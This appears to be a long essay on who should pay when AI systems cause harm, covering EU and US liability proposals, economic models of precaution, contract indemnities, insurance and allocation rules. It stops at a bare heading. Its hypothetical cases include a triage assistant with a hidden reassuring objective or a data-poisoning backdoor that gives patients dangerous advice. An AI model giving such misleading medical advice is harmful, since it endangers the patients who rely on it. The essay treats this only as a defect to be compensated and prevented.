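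Members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments' reluctance to agree, and said that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some aspects of liability. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

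Kokalari's answer doesn't deal with compensation. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei points out that a company can be fined under the AI Act, but the victim doesn't receive the money. Síkela's answer is stronger for a patient who sues the developer in version A, because the Directive doesn't require proof of fault. It is weaker for a patient who has to prove that the clinics were negligent, or for someone who suffered discrimination but no injury.

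Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI as well. The Directive would often not apply at that stage, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it didn't put the product on the market or into service. If a developer's AI agent damaged a company's system during a test, the company couldn't claim under the Directive anyway, because only natural persons can.

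### Proposals in the US Senate

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective design or missing warnings. It would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Clinics that used the assistant as intended would generally not be liable for mistakes in its training. The software firm could be liable if its fine-tuning counted as a substantial modification.

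A later proposal appears to be broader. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. If "users" includes ordinary deployers, a company could be liable without modifying anything. But the senators' main concern is misuse, and a clinic whose assistant gives bad advice because of a hidden training defect hasn't misused it.

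## Who can prevent the harm, and who gains from the wrong

Some of these laws and proposals could make the clinics pay for a training defect even though they did nothing wrong. Apart from a victim's need for somebody to sue, there are two main arguments for this. One is that liability would give the clinics a reason to prevent harm. The other is that the clinics gained from somebody else's wrong, and shouldn't keep the gain while the victim goes uncompensated.

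### The cheapest cost avoider

The argument from prevention has four premises:

1. A company takes too little care when other people bear the harm, and liability corrects this.
2. The company can take a precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.
3. The company can find out in time what that precaution is.
4. Making this company liable doesn't discourage another company from doing something more useful.

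If all four are true, there is a reason to make the company pay even if nobody can blame it. They might all be true of the clinics in version A, where ordinary testing could reveal the problem, but probably not in version B, where it almost certainly wouldn't. The effect on other companies is easy to overlook but matters a great deal.

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this argument its best-known form in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. He wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost, whether or not it was at fault. If a court can't tell which party that is, Calabresi would choose the party that can most cheaply pay somebody else to act.

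In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff compared this approach with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand used in 1947. Under Hand's formula, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The court has to do that calculation itself. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court ask only which party was in the best position to do the calculation and act on it, and then hold that party strictly liable.

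This could make AI cases easier to decide. A judge would struggle to work out what a backdoor scan should have cost or detected in a particular year, but could much more easily see that the company that chose the training data was better placed than a clinic to decide how to screen it.

### A worked example

Suppose 50 deployers use the same model, and there is a 10% chance that a training defect will cause $100 million of harm. If it does, each deployer's patients will suffer $2 million of that harm. If nobody takes precautions, the expected cost is $10 million.

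The developer could screen its training data for $2 million, which would cut the chance of harm to 2%. The expected harm would then be $2 million, making the total cost $4 million. If all 50 deployers tested the model instead, they would spend $5 million between them and cut the chance only to 8%. The total cost would then be $13 million, which is worse than doing nothing.

Suppose only the deployers are liable, and they can't recover anything from the developer. Each faces an expected loss of $200,000. A test would cost each deployer $100,000 and save it $40,000, so none tests. The developer bears none of the loss, so it doesn't screen, and the total cost stays at $10 million. If the developer is liable instead, it spends $2 million to avoid $8 million of expected harm, and the total falls to $4 million.

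The deployers could in theory pay the developer to screen, which would cost each of them $40,000 and save each $160,000. But each would prefer to let the other 49 pay, and none could easily check that the developer had done the work. A liable developer can simply raise its price to cover its costs. Even if it passed on the whole $4 million, each deployer would pay $80,000 more, less than half of the $200,000 risk it would otherwise carry.

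A developer can have a financial reason to screen even if it bears only part of the loss. Screening prevents $8 million of expected harm and costs $2 million, so it is worthwhile for a developer that bears at least a quarter of the harm. The law could therefore let patients collect from a clinic first, as long as the clinic can recover enough of the money from the developer.

The answer changes if the deployers have a better precaution. Suppose the defect makes the assistant understate chest pain, and the developer's screening rarely catches it, so screening cuts the chance of harm only to 9%. The deployers could send every message about chest pain to a nurse, at a combined cost of $1 million, which would cut the chance to 2%. The total cost is now $11 million with screening alone and $3 million with the nurses alone. The deployers would involve the nurses if they were liable. If the developer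 were liable instead, it wouldn't screen, and the deployers would have no financial reason to involve the nurses.

The economist Steven Shavell has stressed a harder case, in which several parties each need a reason to take care. Suppose screening works as well as it did at first, but a shared set of test cases lets each deployer test for $12,000, or $600,000 in all. Testing halves whatever risk remains. If the developer screens and the deployers test, the chance of harm falls to 1% and the total cost is $3.6 million.

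The table gives the total expected cost in millions of dollars. It assumes that each precaution removes the same proportion of the risk with or without the other.

| Who takes precautions | Screening works best | Nurses work best | Both are worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer only | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Deployers only | 13 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Both | 8.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

When both precautions are worthwhile, making one side liable for everything leaves the other with no reason to act. Splitting the loss in fixed shares doesn't work either. If the deployers test, screening prevents another $4 million of expected harm, so the developer will spend $2 million on screening only if it bears at least half of the loss. If the developer screens, testing prevents another $1 million, so the deployers will spend $600,000 on testing only if they bear at least 60%. The shares would have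 to add up to at least 110%. Schwartz and Scott found a similar problem with the owners and buyers of stolen goods.

One solution is to make the developer pay unless a deployer skipped a test that was worth doing. That deployer then pays for the harm to its own patients, so skipping the test saves it $12,000 but exposes it to an expected loss of $40,000. The developer still pays whenever the deployers have tested, so it screens. But a court has to decide which tests were worth doing, the kind of calculation Calabresi and Hirschoff hoped to avoid.

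Version B looks most like the case where screening works best. Version A could be like either of the others, depending on how well the clinics know which symptoms the assistant gets wrong. In version C, the developer copied the textbooks before the clinics could do anything about it, so making the clinics liable could prevent piracy only by influencing which supplier they choose.

### How downstream rules can weaken upstream effort

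The developer in the worked example either screens or doesn't, but real developers choose how much screening to do, and they may do less if a customer has to make up the difference. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this problem mathematically. A developer first brings an AI model to some level of safety, and an integrator then adds more. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every extra bit costs more than the last. A safer product earns more money, which the two companies share.

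In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the integrator, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the product's current level. Under the model's formulas, the developer now does best by adding nothing, so the integrator has to supply all 0.49, which costs about 0.240. It still does so because its half of the revenue is 0.245. The developer collects its own 0.245 without spending anything. Safety falls slightly, and the integrator's profit almost disappears.

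With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule would, and a floor just above 0.375 makes it almost a quarter less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak downstream floor has this effect. In a revised version of the paper, they extend the result to companies that invest in performance as well as safety, and find that bargaining over the revenue doesn't prevent the effect.

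By contrast, a strict downstream rule with a floor above 0.5 makes the product safer as long as both companies stay in the market. But the integrator does nearly all the safety work. At a floor of 0.6, the developer adds only about 0.05 and the integrator makes no profit.

Rules for both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without a rule that binds them both, the companies couldn't rely on a promise to reach these levels. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the integrator would maximize its profit by adding only 0.25, earning 0.3125 and leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer would expect this and invest less.

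In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a downstream rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. He says the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

A negligence standard is somewhat like the floor in the model, because a company that meets it pays nothing. Strict liability is less like a floor, because a company pays for every injury, however careful it was. But if only the clinics are strictly liable, and they have no recourse against the developer, the developer can still leave the work of preventing harm to them.

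The model also assumes that the integrator can do whatever safety work the developer leaves out, which is often false for a hidden backdoor. In the example, safety falls by only 0.01 because the integrator replaces nearly everything the developer stopped doing. If the developer stopped screening for poisoned data, the integrator might replace very little of that work. But customers can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, so the market may not reward much screening anyway. If so, a bad liability rule would have less screening to eliminate.

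### Whether liability after the event is enough

Making the developer liable avoids this problem but may create another. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that, for the most advanced AI, liability after the event is by itself "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

Liability is inadequate partly because a developer can't lose more than it owns, so the threat is too weak to deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company. It can also be perverse, because it discourages developers from looking for dangers. The emails, reports and test results from investigating a risk may show that the developer took care, but they can also help an injured person prove that the model caused the injury and that the developer knew about the danger. Proof of knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Makers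 of toxic chemicals have long had the same reason not to look, but it is more worrying with AI because the public depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

Requiring victims to prove causation can even favor developers who release their models in the riskier way. A developer that hosts its model may have logs showing that a criminal used it in a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used.

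Ramakrishnan doesn't think strict liability would solve this, because evidence that a model caused harm would then be even more dangerous to its developer. Under negligence law, a developer could at least lose the case for choosing the riskier release without a good reason. Strict liability might also make developers hold back useful features, since they would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. To help injured people, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide, without any other evidence of carelessness.

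Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, favours strict liability. Under negligence law, a developer is liable only if it failed to take a precaution it should have taken, and if nobody could have predicted a model's behaviour, there may have been no such failure. Economists make the related point that negligence law makes a truck driver drive carefully, but courts don't ask whether he needed to take the long scenic route. Weil adds that a victim who shows that the developer skipped a test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury.

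According to Ramakrishnan, courts can find that releasing a model was itself negligent, much as they can with a drug that is too harmful to sell, and they often relax the requirement to prove causation when proof would be unfairly difficult. This is a good answer for a model that was plainly too dangerous to release, but a weaker one in version B, where the release might have looked reasonable. If no known method would have found the backdoor, the patient would probably get nothing under negligence law.

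The best reply to the argument about perverse incentives is that the law can leave developers worse off for not knowing about defects in their models. The EU's new Directive already does this to some extent through its rules on undiscoverable defects and withheld evidence, so a developer gains much less by not testing its model.

Ramakrishnan considers similar ideas, such as extra damages against developers that failed to investigate and disclose the harm they caused, or that didn't employ independent evaluators, and making directors pay personally after a catastrophe. But he doubts any change to liability would be enough. He wants a law that requires developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work. In 2024 he called tort law, which includes negligence, the best way to regulate AI, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous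 capabilities are now emerging.

This argument is strong against relying on liability alone to prevent disasters, but much weaker against liability for ordinary injuries. One patient's claim won't bankrupt a leading developer, and safety inspections don't compensate the patient. Ramakrishnan would keep liability as a backstop, partly because powerful companies can capture their regulators.

Clinics have a similar reason not to test the assistant. Suppose a clinic tests it, finds that it understated the urgency of 2 in 1,000 urgent cases, and keeps using it. If a patient is later hurt, the test report is evidence against the clinic. If liability depended only on what clinics knew, a clinic that never tested would be the safest in court. A sensible rule would also consider what a reasonable test would have shown.

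### Innocent people who gain from a wrong

Preventing harm is a reason to make people pay only if making them pay changes what somebody does. The argument from benefit can apply even when it is too late to prevent the harm. It has three premises: somebody wronged the victim, an innocent person is better off because of that wrong, and a person in that position owes the victim something, at least if the wrongdoer doesn't pay.

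Suppose the developer in version C saved money by pirating textbooks and passed some of the savings on to the clinics, which pay $60,000 a year for the assistant instead of $75,000. The developer then goes bankrupt without paying the publishers. The clinics have gained $15,000 a year from a wrong they knew nothing about, and the question is whether they owe the publishers any of that money.

The political philosopher Daniel Butt defended this kind of duty in a 2007 paper, *On Benefiting from Injustice*, arguing that it follows from taking the wrong seriously. If the clinics sincerely believe that the developer should never have pirated the books, they can't easily justify keeping what they gained from the piracy while the publishers are still worse off because of it. Butt has written mainly about historical injustices, where the wrongdoers are often dead and can't pay.

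Philosophers had already argued about similar cases. In a 1975 example by Robert Fullinwider, a man pays a construction crew to repave his driveway, but an enemy secretly changes the instructions so the crew paves the man's neighbour's driveway instead. The neighbour is away on holiday and comes home to a new driveway. Fullinwider thought the neighbour didn't owe the man any money, because the neighbour had never asked for the work and had no chance to refuse it.

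The clinics chose to buy the assistant, but they couldn't refuse to benefit from the piracy until they knew about it. The case for making them pay is therefore stronger for savings they make after they find out, provided that they can switch to another assistant without putting patients at risk.

In 2013, Carl Knight raised a different objection, that the examples people use to support this duty would equally support a duty on anyone who has been lucky. Suppose one clinic saves $15,000 because of piracy and another saves $15,000 because electricity gets cheaper. Neither did anything to deserve the money. If a publisher has lost $15,000, it isn't obvious why only the first clinic should help.

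Butt's defenders can answer that the first clinic's gain and the publisher's loss come from the same wrong. That connection is real but may not be enough to create a duty. Christian Barry and David Wiens argued in 2016 that innocent beneficiaries have a special duty to the victim only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. Someone who keeps a stolen painting sustains the harm, because the owner is still without it. If the developer has already paid the publishers in full, the clinics' lower price doesn't deprive anyone of money they are owed, so on this view the clinics owe nothing. If the publishers are still unpaid, the answer is less clear, because the clinics don't have anything that once belonged to the publishers.

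### Returning a gain or paying full damages

Even if Butt is right, his reasoning suggests a limit on what the clinics could owe, because they no longer benefit from the wrong once they have given up everything they gained from it. If they had saved $15,000 but spent $10,000 connecting the assistant to their website, and would lose that money if they stopped using the assistant, they could reasonably say they were only $5,000 better off. The publishers might have lost millions, but Butt's argument gives no reason for the clinics to cover more than they gained.

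The argument also may not apply to the clinics. If the developer charged the normal market price and kept the savings from piracy as profit, the clinics gained nothing from the wrong, even if they found the assistant very useful. The claim would then be against the developer, and perhaps against the investors who received the profit.

The argument gives even less support for making the clinics pay an injured patient. In version A, the clinics benefited from having an assistant, but not from its tendency to understate symptoms. At most, they might have paid less because the developer skipped some safety work. In the worked example, screening cost $2 million, so if the developer skipped it and passed on the whole saving, each of the 50 deployers gained $40,000. A patient with a $500,000 injury could use the argument to claim only that $40,000. In version B, the stranger's poisoned pages probably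 enriched nobody in the chain.

A different argument about benefit might support full damages. Many lawyers think that a business which profits from a risky activity should compensate people for the injuries the activity typically causes, even if no one did wrong and the damages exceed what the business gained. If the clinics use the assistant to save money on nurses, and it will predictably give some patients bad advice, compensating those patients looks like an ordinary cost of using it. The argument is weaker for a planted backdoor, which is hardly a typical result of running a triage website. The argument also applies to the developer, which makes money from all 50 deployers, so it can't settle how the developer and the clinics should divide the damages.

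## Indemnities, liability caps and insurance

Contracts signed before anyone was hurt often determine how the developer and the clinics divide the damages. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits what one company can recover from another. These terms don't reduce what the clinics owe an injured patient, but they can determine who ultimately bears the cost.

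Suppose a patient wins $500,000 from the clinics because the software firm fine-tuned the assistant carelessly. The clinics pay the firm $60,000 a year, and their contract caps the firm's liability at one year's fees. Even if the firm was entirely to blame, the clinics recover only $60,000 from it and bear the other $440,000.

### Copyright indemnities

Large developers give business customers valuable protection, but mostly against intellectual property claims. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company will defend paying customers against claims that its training data or model output infringes someone's rights, and will pay any judgment. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a similar promise about output. Google Cloud covers claims about training data and output. Microsoft (2024) promises to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products and its Azure OpenAI service,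 which sells access to OpenAI's models.

Customers can lose this protection in several ways. The table draws on the companies' own terms and, for Google's exclusions, on Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

| Company | Who gets the indemnity | Some ways to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paying business customers | Modifying the service or its output; combining either with other technology |
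| OpenAI | Enterprise customers and those who build on its models | Switching off or ignoring filters; modifying output or combining it with other products; fine-tuning on files the customer had no right to use |
| Google | Paying customers of listed services | Disabling filters; using output after its owner complains; fine-tuning on data the customer had no right to use |
| Microsoft | Commercial customers of Copilot and Azure OpenAI | Leaving out a required instruction, test or filter |

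Fine-tuning doesn't automatically end the protection. Anthropic excludes a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from the customer's modifications or combinations. If the software firm fine-tuned a model on its own triage conversations, the indemnity should still cover a publisher's complaint about pirated books in the original training. OpenAI's exclusion for output has no such limit. Read literally, it could remove the protection from almost any integrator, because integrators combine a model's output with their own products. A court might well read it more narrowly.

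Microsoft's conditions are the most detailed. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what customers building on Azure OpenAI have had to do since December 2023. They must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test their product for copied material and keep a report of the results. Products that generate open-ended text also need certain filters switched on. A customer without a report loses its protection, which gives it a reason to test, whereas clinics may avoid testing for bad advice in case the results are used against them.

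In version C, the developer's indemnity may not cover the clinics, because the developer's customer is the software firm. The clinics need a similar promise from that firm. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls integrators the "squeezed middle", because their customers may demand protection that the integrators can't get from the developer. The patients whose forum posts the developer scraped also have a privacy claim, which an indemnity for intellectual property doesn't cover.

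The clinics may lose the assistant even if their indemnity is valid. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, if a service is likely to face an infringement claim, OpenAI must get permission for customers to keep using it, or replace or modify it. If neither option is commercially practicable, OpenAI may end the contract and refund any prepaid fees, but that refund would not cover the cost of testing a replacement.

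### Injuries and poisoned data

None of these indemnities covers a claim by a patient injured by bad advice, whether the cause is a misaligned objective or poisoned data. In versions A and B, the software firm would have to rely on its other rights against the developer, which are much weaker. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and doesn't promise that output is accurate. It limits its liability for anything outside the indemnity to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence or strict product liability.

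The May 2025 OpenAI agreement has the same cap but makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The exception might help a customer if OpenAI's staff knew about a backdoor and released the model anyway, but probably not if a few poisoned pages got past reasonable screening. OpenAI also tells customers that its services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, which would weaken a claim by a firm that used them for triage.

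Both companies also exclude indirect losses. If a court treated the firm's payment to the clinics as an indirect loss, the firm might recover even less than the cap.

There is some reason to treat copyright claims differently from injury claims. The developer chose the training data, and a publisher's complaint about it is much the same whichever customer it sues. The risk of injury depends far more on how the customer uses the model. A clinic and a shoe shop may pay the same price per word of output, and the developer may not know which is which. A promise to cover every injury would most attract customers with the most dangerous uses.

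Contracts can also pass a patient's claim back down the chain. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement requires customers to indemnify the company against claims related to the applications they build, and the agreement's liability cap doesn't apply to this indemnity. Suppose the software firm had signed similar terms in the earlier case, where the clinics paid a patient $500,000 although the developer was 70% responsible and the firm 20%. The clinics have no contract with the developer and recover its full $350,000 share. They recover only $60,000 of the firm's $100,000 share because the firm's liability to them is capped. The developer then claims its $350,000 from the firm under the indemnity.

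The firm ends up paying $410,000, the clinics $90,000 and the developer nothing. Many American courts would refuse to make the firm pay for the developer's own negligence unless the contract clearly required it. Anthropic's terms are narrower, and mainly require customers to cover claims about data they supplied or uses that broke the company's rules.

### How a cap can stop a developer from screening

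In the earlier example, 50 deployers used a model with a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and the developer could cut that chance to 2% by spending $2 million on screening. Suppose patients can sue only the deployers. Each deployer pays the developer $100,000 a year and can recover no more than one year's fees from it, so together they can recover at most $5 million.

The developer expects to pay $500,000 (10% of $5 million) without screening and $100,000 (2%) with it. Screening costs $2 million and saves the developer $400,000, so the developer doesn't screen, even though screening would prevent $8 million of expected harm. The total cap would have to reach $25 million, or five years' fees, for screening to pay for itself.

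The developer might still screen to protect its reputation. If a scandal would cost it another $20 million in lost profit, screening would save a further $1.6 million on average and just break even. This incentive is weaker for a backdoor that customers may never trace to the developer.

If patients can sue the developer directly, the cap doesn't limit their claims, because they never agreed to it. That makes screening worthwhile for the developer again, unless its customers have promised to reimburse it and can afford to.

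### When there is nobody to recover from

Even an uncapped indemnity protects a deployer only as far as the developer can pay. If a bankrupt developer pays its ordinary creditors ten cents on the dollar, a deployer with a $2 million claim gets $200,000. Indemnities are least reliable when a defect does the most harm, because every deployer that uses the model could claim at once and bankrupt the developer.

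A deployer that downloads free weights may have no contractual promise to enforce. Many developers release weights under standard open-source licences, such as the MIT licence, that disclaim all warranties and liability. The deployer might still ask a court to make the developer contribute to a patient's damages, but the developer would rely on the disclaimer. If the developer is abroad, the deployer may also struggle to sue it or enforce a judgment.

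American companies often use models on these terms. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee reported that companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report attributes this to low prices, easy customisation and good performance. The committees worry mainly about national security, but a deployer that downloads an American model under the same kind of licence has just as little contractual protection.

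According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's account of part of the report, Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash has authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and said that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so neither would have a negotiated indemnity. Airbnb can probably absorb a large claim, but a small clinic that made the same choice might not survive one.

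A deployer may not know who trained its model. Anysphere used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to build the main model in its coding tool Cursor, but this became public only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Its report recommends a standard for recording models' origins and an "AI bill of materials", roughly a list of a system's components. These would help an injured person or a deployer find the developer, but wouldn't require the developer to pay.

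Renting an open model through a large cloud company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), some outside models in Microsoft's catalogue still come under their own licence terms. Customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, generally lose Microsoft's protection against copyright claims over that model's output.

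### Insurance

A deployer that can't recover from its supplier may turn to its insurer. Many older liability policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover it can be disputed. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add generative AI exclusions drafted by Verisk, an insurance data company, to general liability policies. The broadest of these removes cover for bodily injury arising out of generative AI. For some professional and management policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even wider exclusion that applies to any use of AI.

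The clinics' malpractice insurance might cover them instead. They would need to check whether the policy includes advice from software that no doctor or nurse has reviewed.

Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for AI errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. A policy that pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level could suit version A but would be a poor fit for version B, because a backdoor barely changes average accuracy.

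Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering many companies that use the same AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 50 deployers, each with a 10% chance of a $2 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 1%. If all 50 use the same model and a defect would cause all their losses together, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 10% chance of paying $100 million at once. It would have to charge more, hold much larger reserves or limit how many users of one model it covers.

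Such an insurer could also help prevent the harm. The deployers in the example each preferred to let the others pay for screening. An insurer that covers all of them would save $8 million in expected claims if the developer screened, so it could pay the $2 million itself, provided it could check that the developer did the work. Suing the developer afterwards would achieve much less, because an insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the customer's rights against the supplier, and those rights are subject to the same cap.

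### Whether contracts make the legal rule unimportant

Some economists would say it hardly matters which company the law makes liable. If companies can bargain at little expense, they will agree to put the loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, an idea associated with Ronald Coase. In the example, the developer could screen its data and promise to cover all the deployers' losses in return for a higher price, and both sides could gain.

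Companies with enough bargaining power negotiate better terms. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that sophisticated customers increasingly seek testing obligations, accuracy standards and meaningful remedies when they buy services that include AI. It recommends that the supplier bear the risks of producing the work and the customer bear the risks of using it. Under that approach, the supplier would be responsible for a backdoor from training, and the clinics would be responsible for ignoring an agreed rule that a nurse must review urgent cases.

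But Morgan Lewis also finds that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products, the kind a small clinic is likely to buy. Anthropic's standard terms let it change most provisions by posting an update 30 days in advance. Looking for another supplier helps a clinic only if one offers better terms. Bargaining power only partly explains the disclaimers. Suppliers also argue that open-ended liability is out of proportion to their fees, and in the example an unscreened model exposes each deployer to an expected loss of twice the annual fee.

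The bargaining argument also leaves out the patient, who had no say in the contracts between the companies. Suppose the developer and the software firm agree that the firm will bear all injury claims, but the firm has only $50,000 and no insurance. If the law lets a patient with a $500,000 injury sue only the firm, the patient loses at least $450,000. If the patient can also sue the developer and no contract can limit that claim, as under the EU's new Directive, the developer has a reason to check that the firm can pay before relying on its promise.

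## Seven allocation rules tested on the same cases

Lawmakers and courts have to decide what the companies owe a patient, because contracts can't settle it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who pays for a failure in each part of an AI system. The existing laws are hard to compare because they grew out of disputes about things as different as car brakes, polluted land and stolen watches. Applying several possible rules to the same facts makes their differences easier to see.

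For this comparison, the clinics deal directly with the developer, with no software firm in between, and an injured patient always loses $500,000. Under every rule, the clinics are also responsible for their own carelessness, such as ignoring a warning. The rules differ on who pays for a training-stage defect:

1. Full inheritance: the deployer owes everything the developer would have owed. The developer owes only what it promised the deployer by contract.
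2. Own fault: each company pays only for the share of the harm that its own carelessness caused, and the victim has to prove the carelessness.
3. Inquiry and notice: the developer is strictly liable. The deployer is liable for the whole loss too, unless it made a proper inquiry before using the model and had no notice of the defect. Notice ends this protection for any later harm. The American rules on polluted land and hot goods work in a similar way.
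4. Pay first: the victim can collect the whole loss from the deployer or the developer without proving fault, much as a car buyer can sue the dealer. A deployer that pays can recover the developer's share, and no contract can cap that right.
5. Stand-in: the developer is strictly liable. The deployer takes its place only if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or impossible to identify.
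6. Layer control: each company pays for failures in the parts of the system it controls.
7. Pooled fund: a fund pays the victim and collects the money from developers and deployers.

The layer-control rule comes from *Law at the Speed of AI*. The pooled fund builds on a suggestion in Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026).

The five cases are variations on the earlier ones, and the developer can afford to pay in all of them except the one about free weights:

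- Hidden objective: training taught the model to reassure people. The assistant understates one rare combination of symptoms that no reasonable test would include, and a patient suffers a serious injury.
- Poisoned data: a stranger's web pages taught the model to give dangerous advice when a patient mentions a certain herbal remedy. The advice injures one patient in May. In June researchers publish a warning that names the remedy, and in July the same advice injures another patient.
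- Pirated books: the clinics start using the model in January. In September a court rules that the developer broke the law by training it on pirated textbooks, which cost the publishers $3 million.
- Free weights: the clinics download a free model from an anonymous developer. It has the same hidden objective, and a patient suffers the same injury.
- Fine-tuning: the developer's original model understated urgent symptoms, and later safety training suppressed the problem. The clinics fine-tune the model on friendly conversations, the problem comes back, and a patient is hurt.

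Each cell of the table shows, in order, whether the victim gets compensation, who gains a reason to take care, and whether the clinics could have avoided liability by behaving well.

| Rule | Hidden objective | Poisoned data | Pirated books | Free weights | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | Yes, from the clinics; clinics only; no | Yes, from the clinics; clinics only; only after the warning | Only from customers; clinics only; no | If the clinics can pay; clinics only; only by choosing another model | Yes, from the clinics; clinics only; perhaps, by retesting |
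| Own fault | Only if the developer was careless; developer; yes | May patient only if the developer was careless, July patient at least in part; both; yes | Yes, from the developer; developer; yes | Only if choosing the model was careless; clinics; yes | Only if someone was careless; both; yes, by retesting |
| Inquiry and notice | Yes, from the developer; both; yes | Yes; both; yes | Yes, from the developer; both; yes, with time to switch | Depends on what counts as an inquiry; clinics; unclear | Yes; both; yes, by retesting |
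| Pay first | Yes; mainly the developer; no, but they get the money back | Yes; both; only after the warning | Yes; developer; no, but they get the money back | If the clinics can pay; clinics; only by choosing another model | Yes; both; perhaps, by retesting |
| Stand-in | Yes, from the developer; developer; yes | Yes; both; yes | Yes, from the developer; developer; yes | If the clinics can pay; clinics; only by choosing another model | Yes; depends on who counts as the developer; unclear |
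| Layer control | Yes, from the developer; developer; yes | Yes; both; yes | Yes, from the developer; developer; yes | Only if the clinics control the weights; unclear; unclear | Only after a dispute about layers; both; unclear |
| Pooled fund | Yes; depends on the charges; yes, apart from the charges | Yes; depends on the charges; yes, apart from the charges | Yes; almost nobody, if everyone shares the cost; yes, apart from the charges | Yes; clinics, if they pay into the fund; yes, apart from the charges | Yes; depends on the charges; yes, apart from the charges |

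### Full inheritance and paying first

In the hidden-objective case, the patient can collect $500,000 from the clinics under either full inheritance or the pay-first rule. Under full inheritance, the clinics keep the loss, although no reasonable test would have found the defect. Reed and colleagues object that putting the whole burden on one company makes it liable for things it doesn't know about and can't control.

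Full inheritance also gives the developer little incentive to take care. The pay-first rule protects the patient just as well and passes the cost of the defect back to the developer, so there is little reason to prefer full inheritance.

The pay-first rule works only if the clinics can afford to pay first. Suppose a clinic has $100,000 and no insurance. The patient can take the $100,000 and sue the developer for the rest, but the clinic may have closed by the time it gets its money back. Such a law would probably need to require insurance, but some insurers now exclude AI from their policies.

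The ban on caps could also lead the developer to raise every customer's price to cover injury claims, so a shoe shop would help pay for medical injuries. The developer might instead forbid medical use. That would be sensible for a model that can't do triage safely, but it could take a useful tool away from patients.

American lawmakers have proposed or adopted weaker limits on contracts. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Congress, would bar developers from "unreasonably" limiting their liability to deployers by contract, so a court might still enforce a cap it considered high enough. A new Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, voids contract terms that make one company cover the cost of the other's illegal discrimination. It would stop a developer from making a clinic that used the product as intended pay for the developer's own discrimination, but it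 doesn't cover injuries.

### Patients and publishers need different rules

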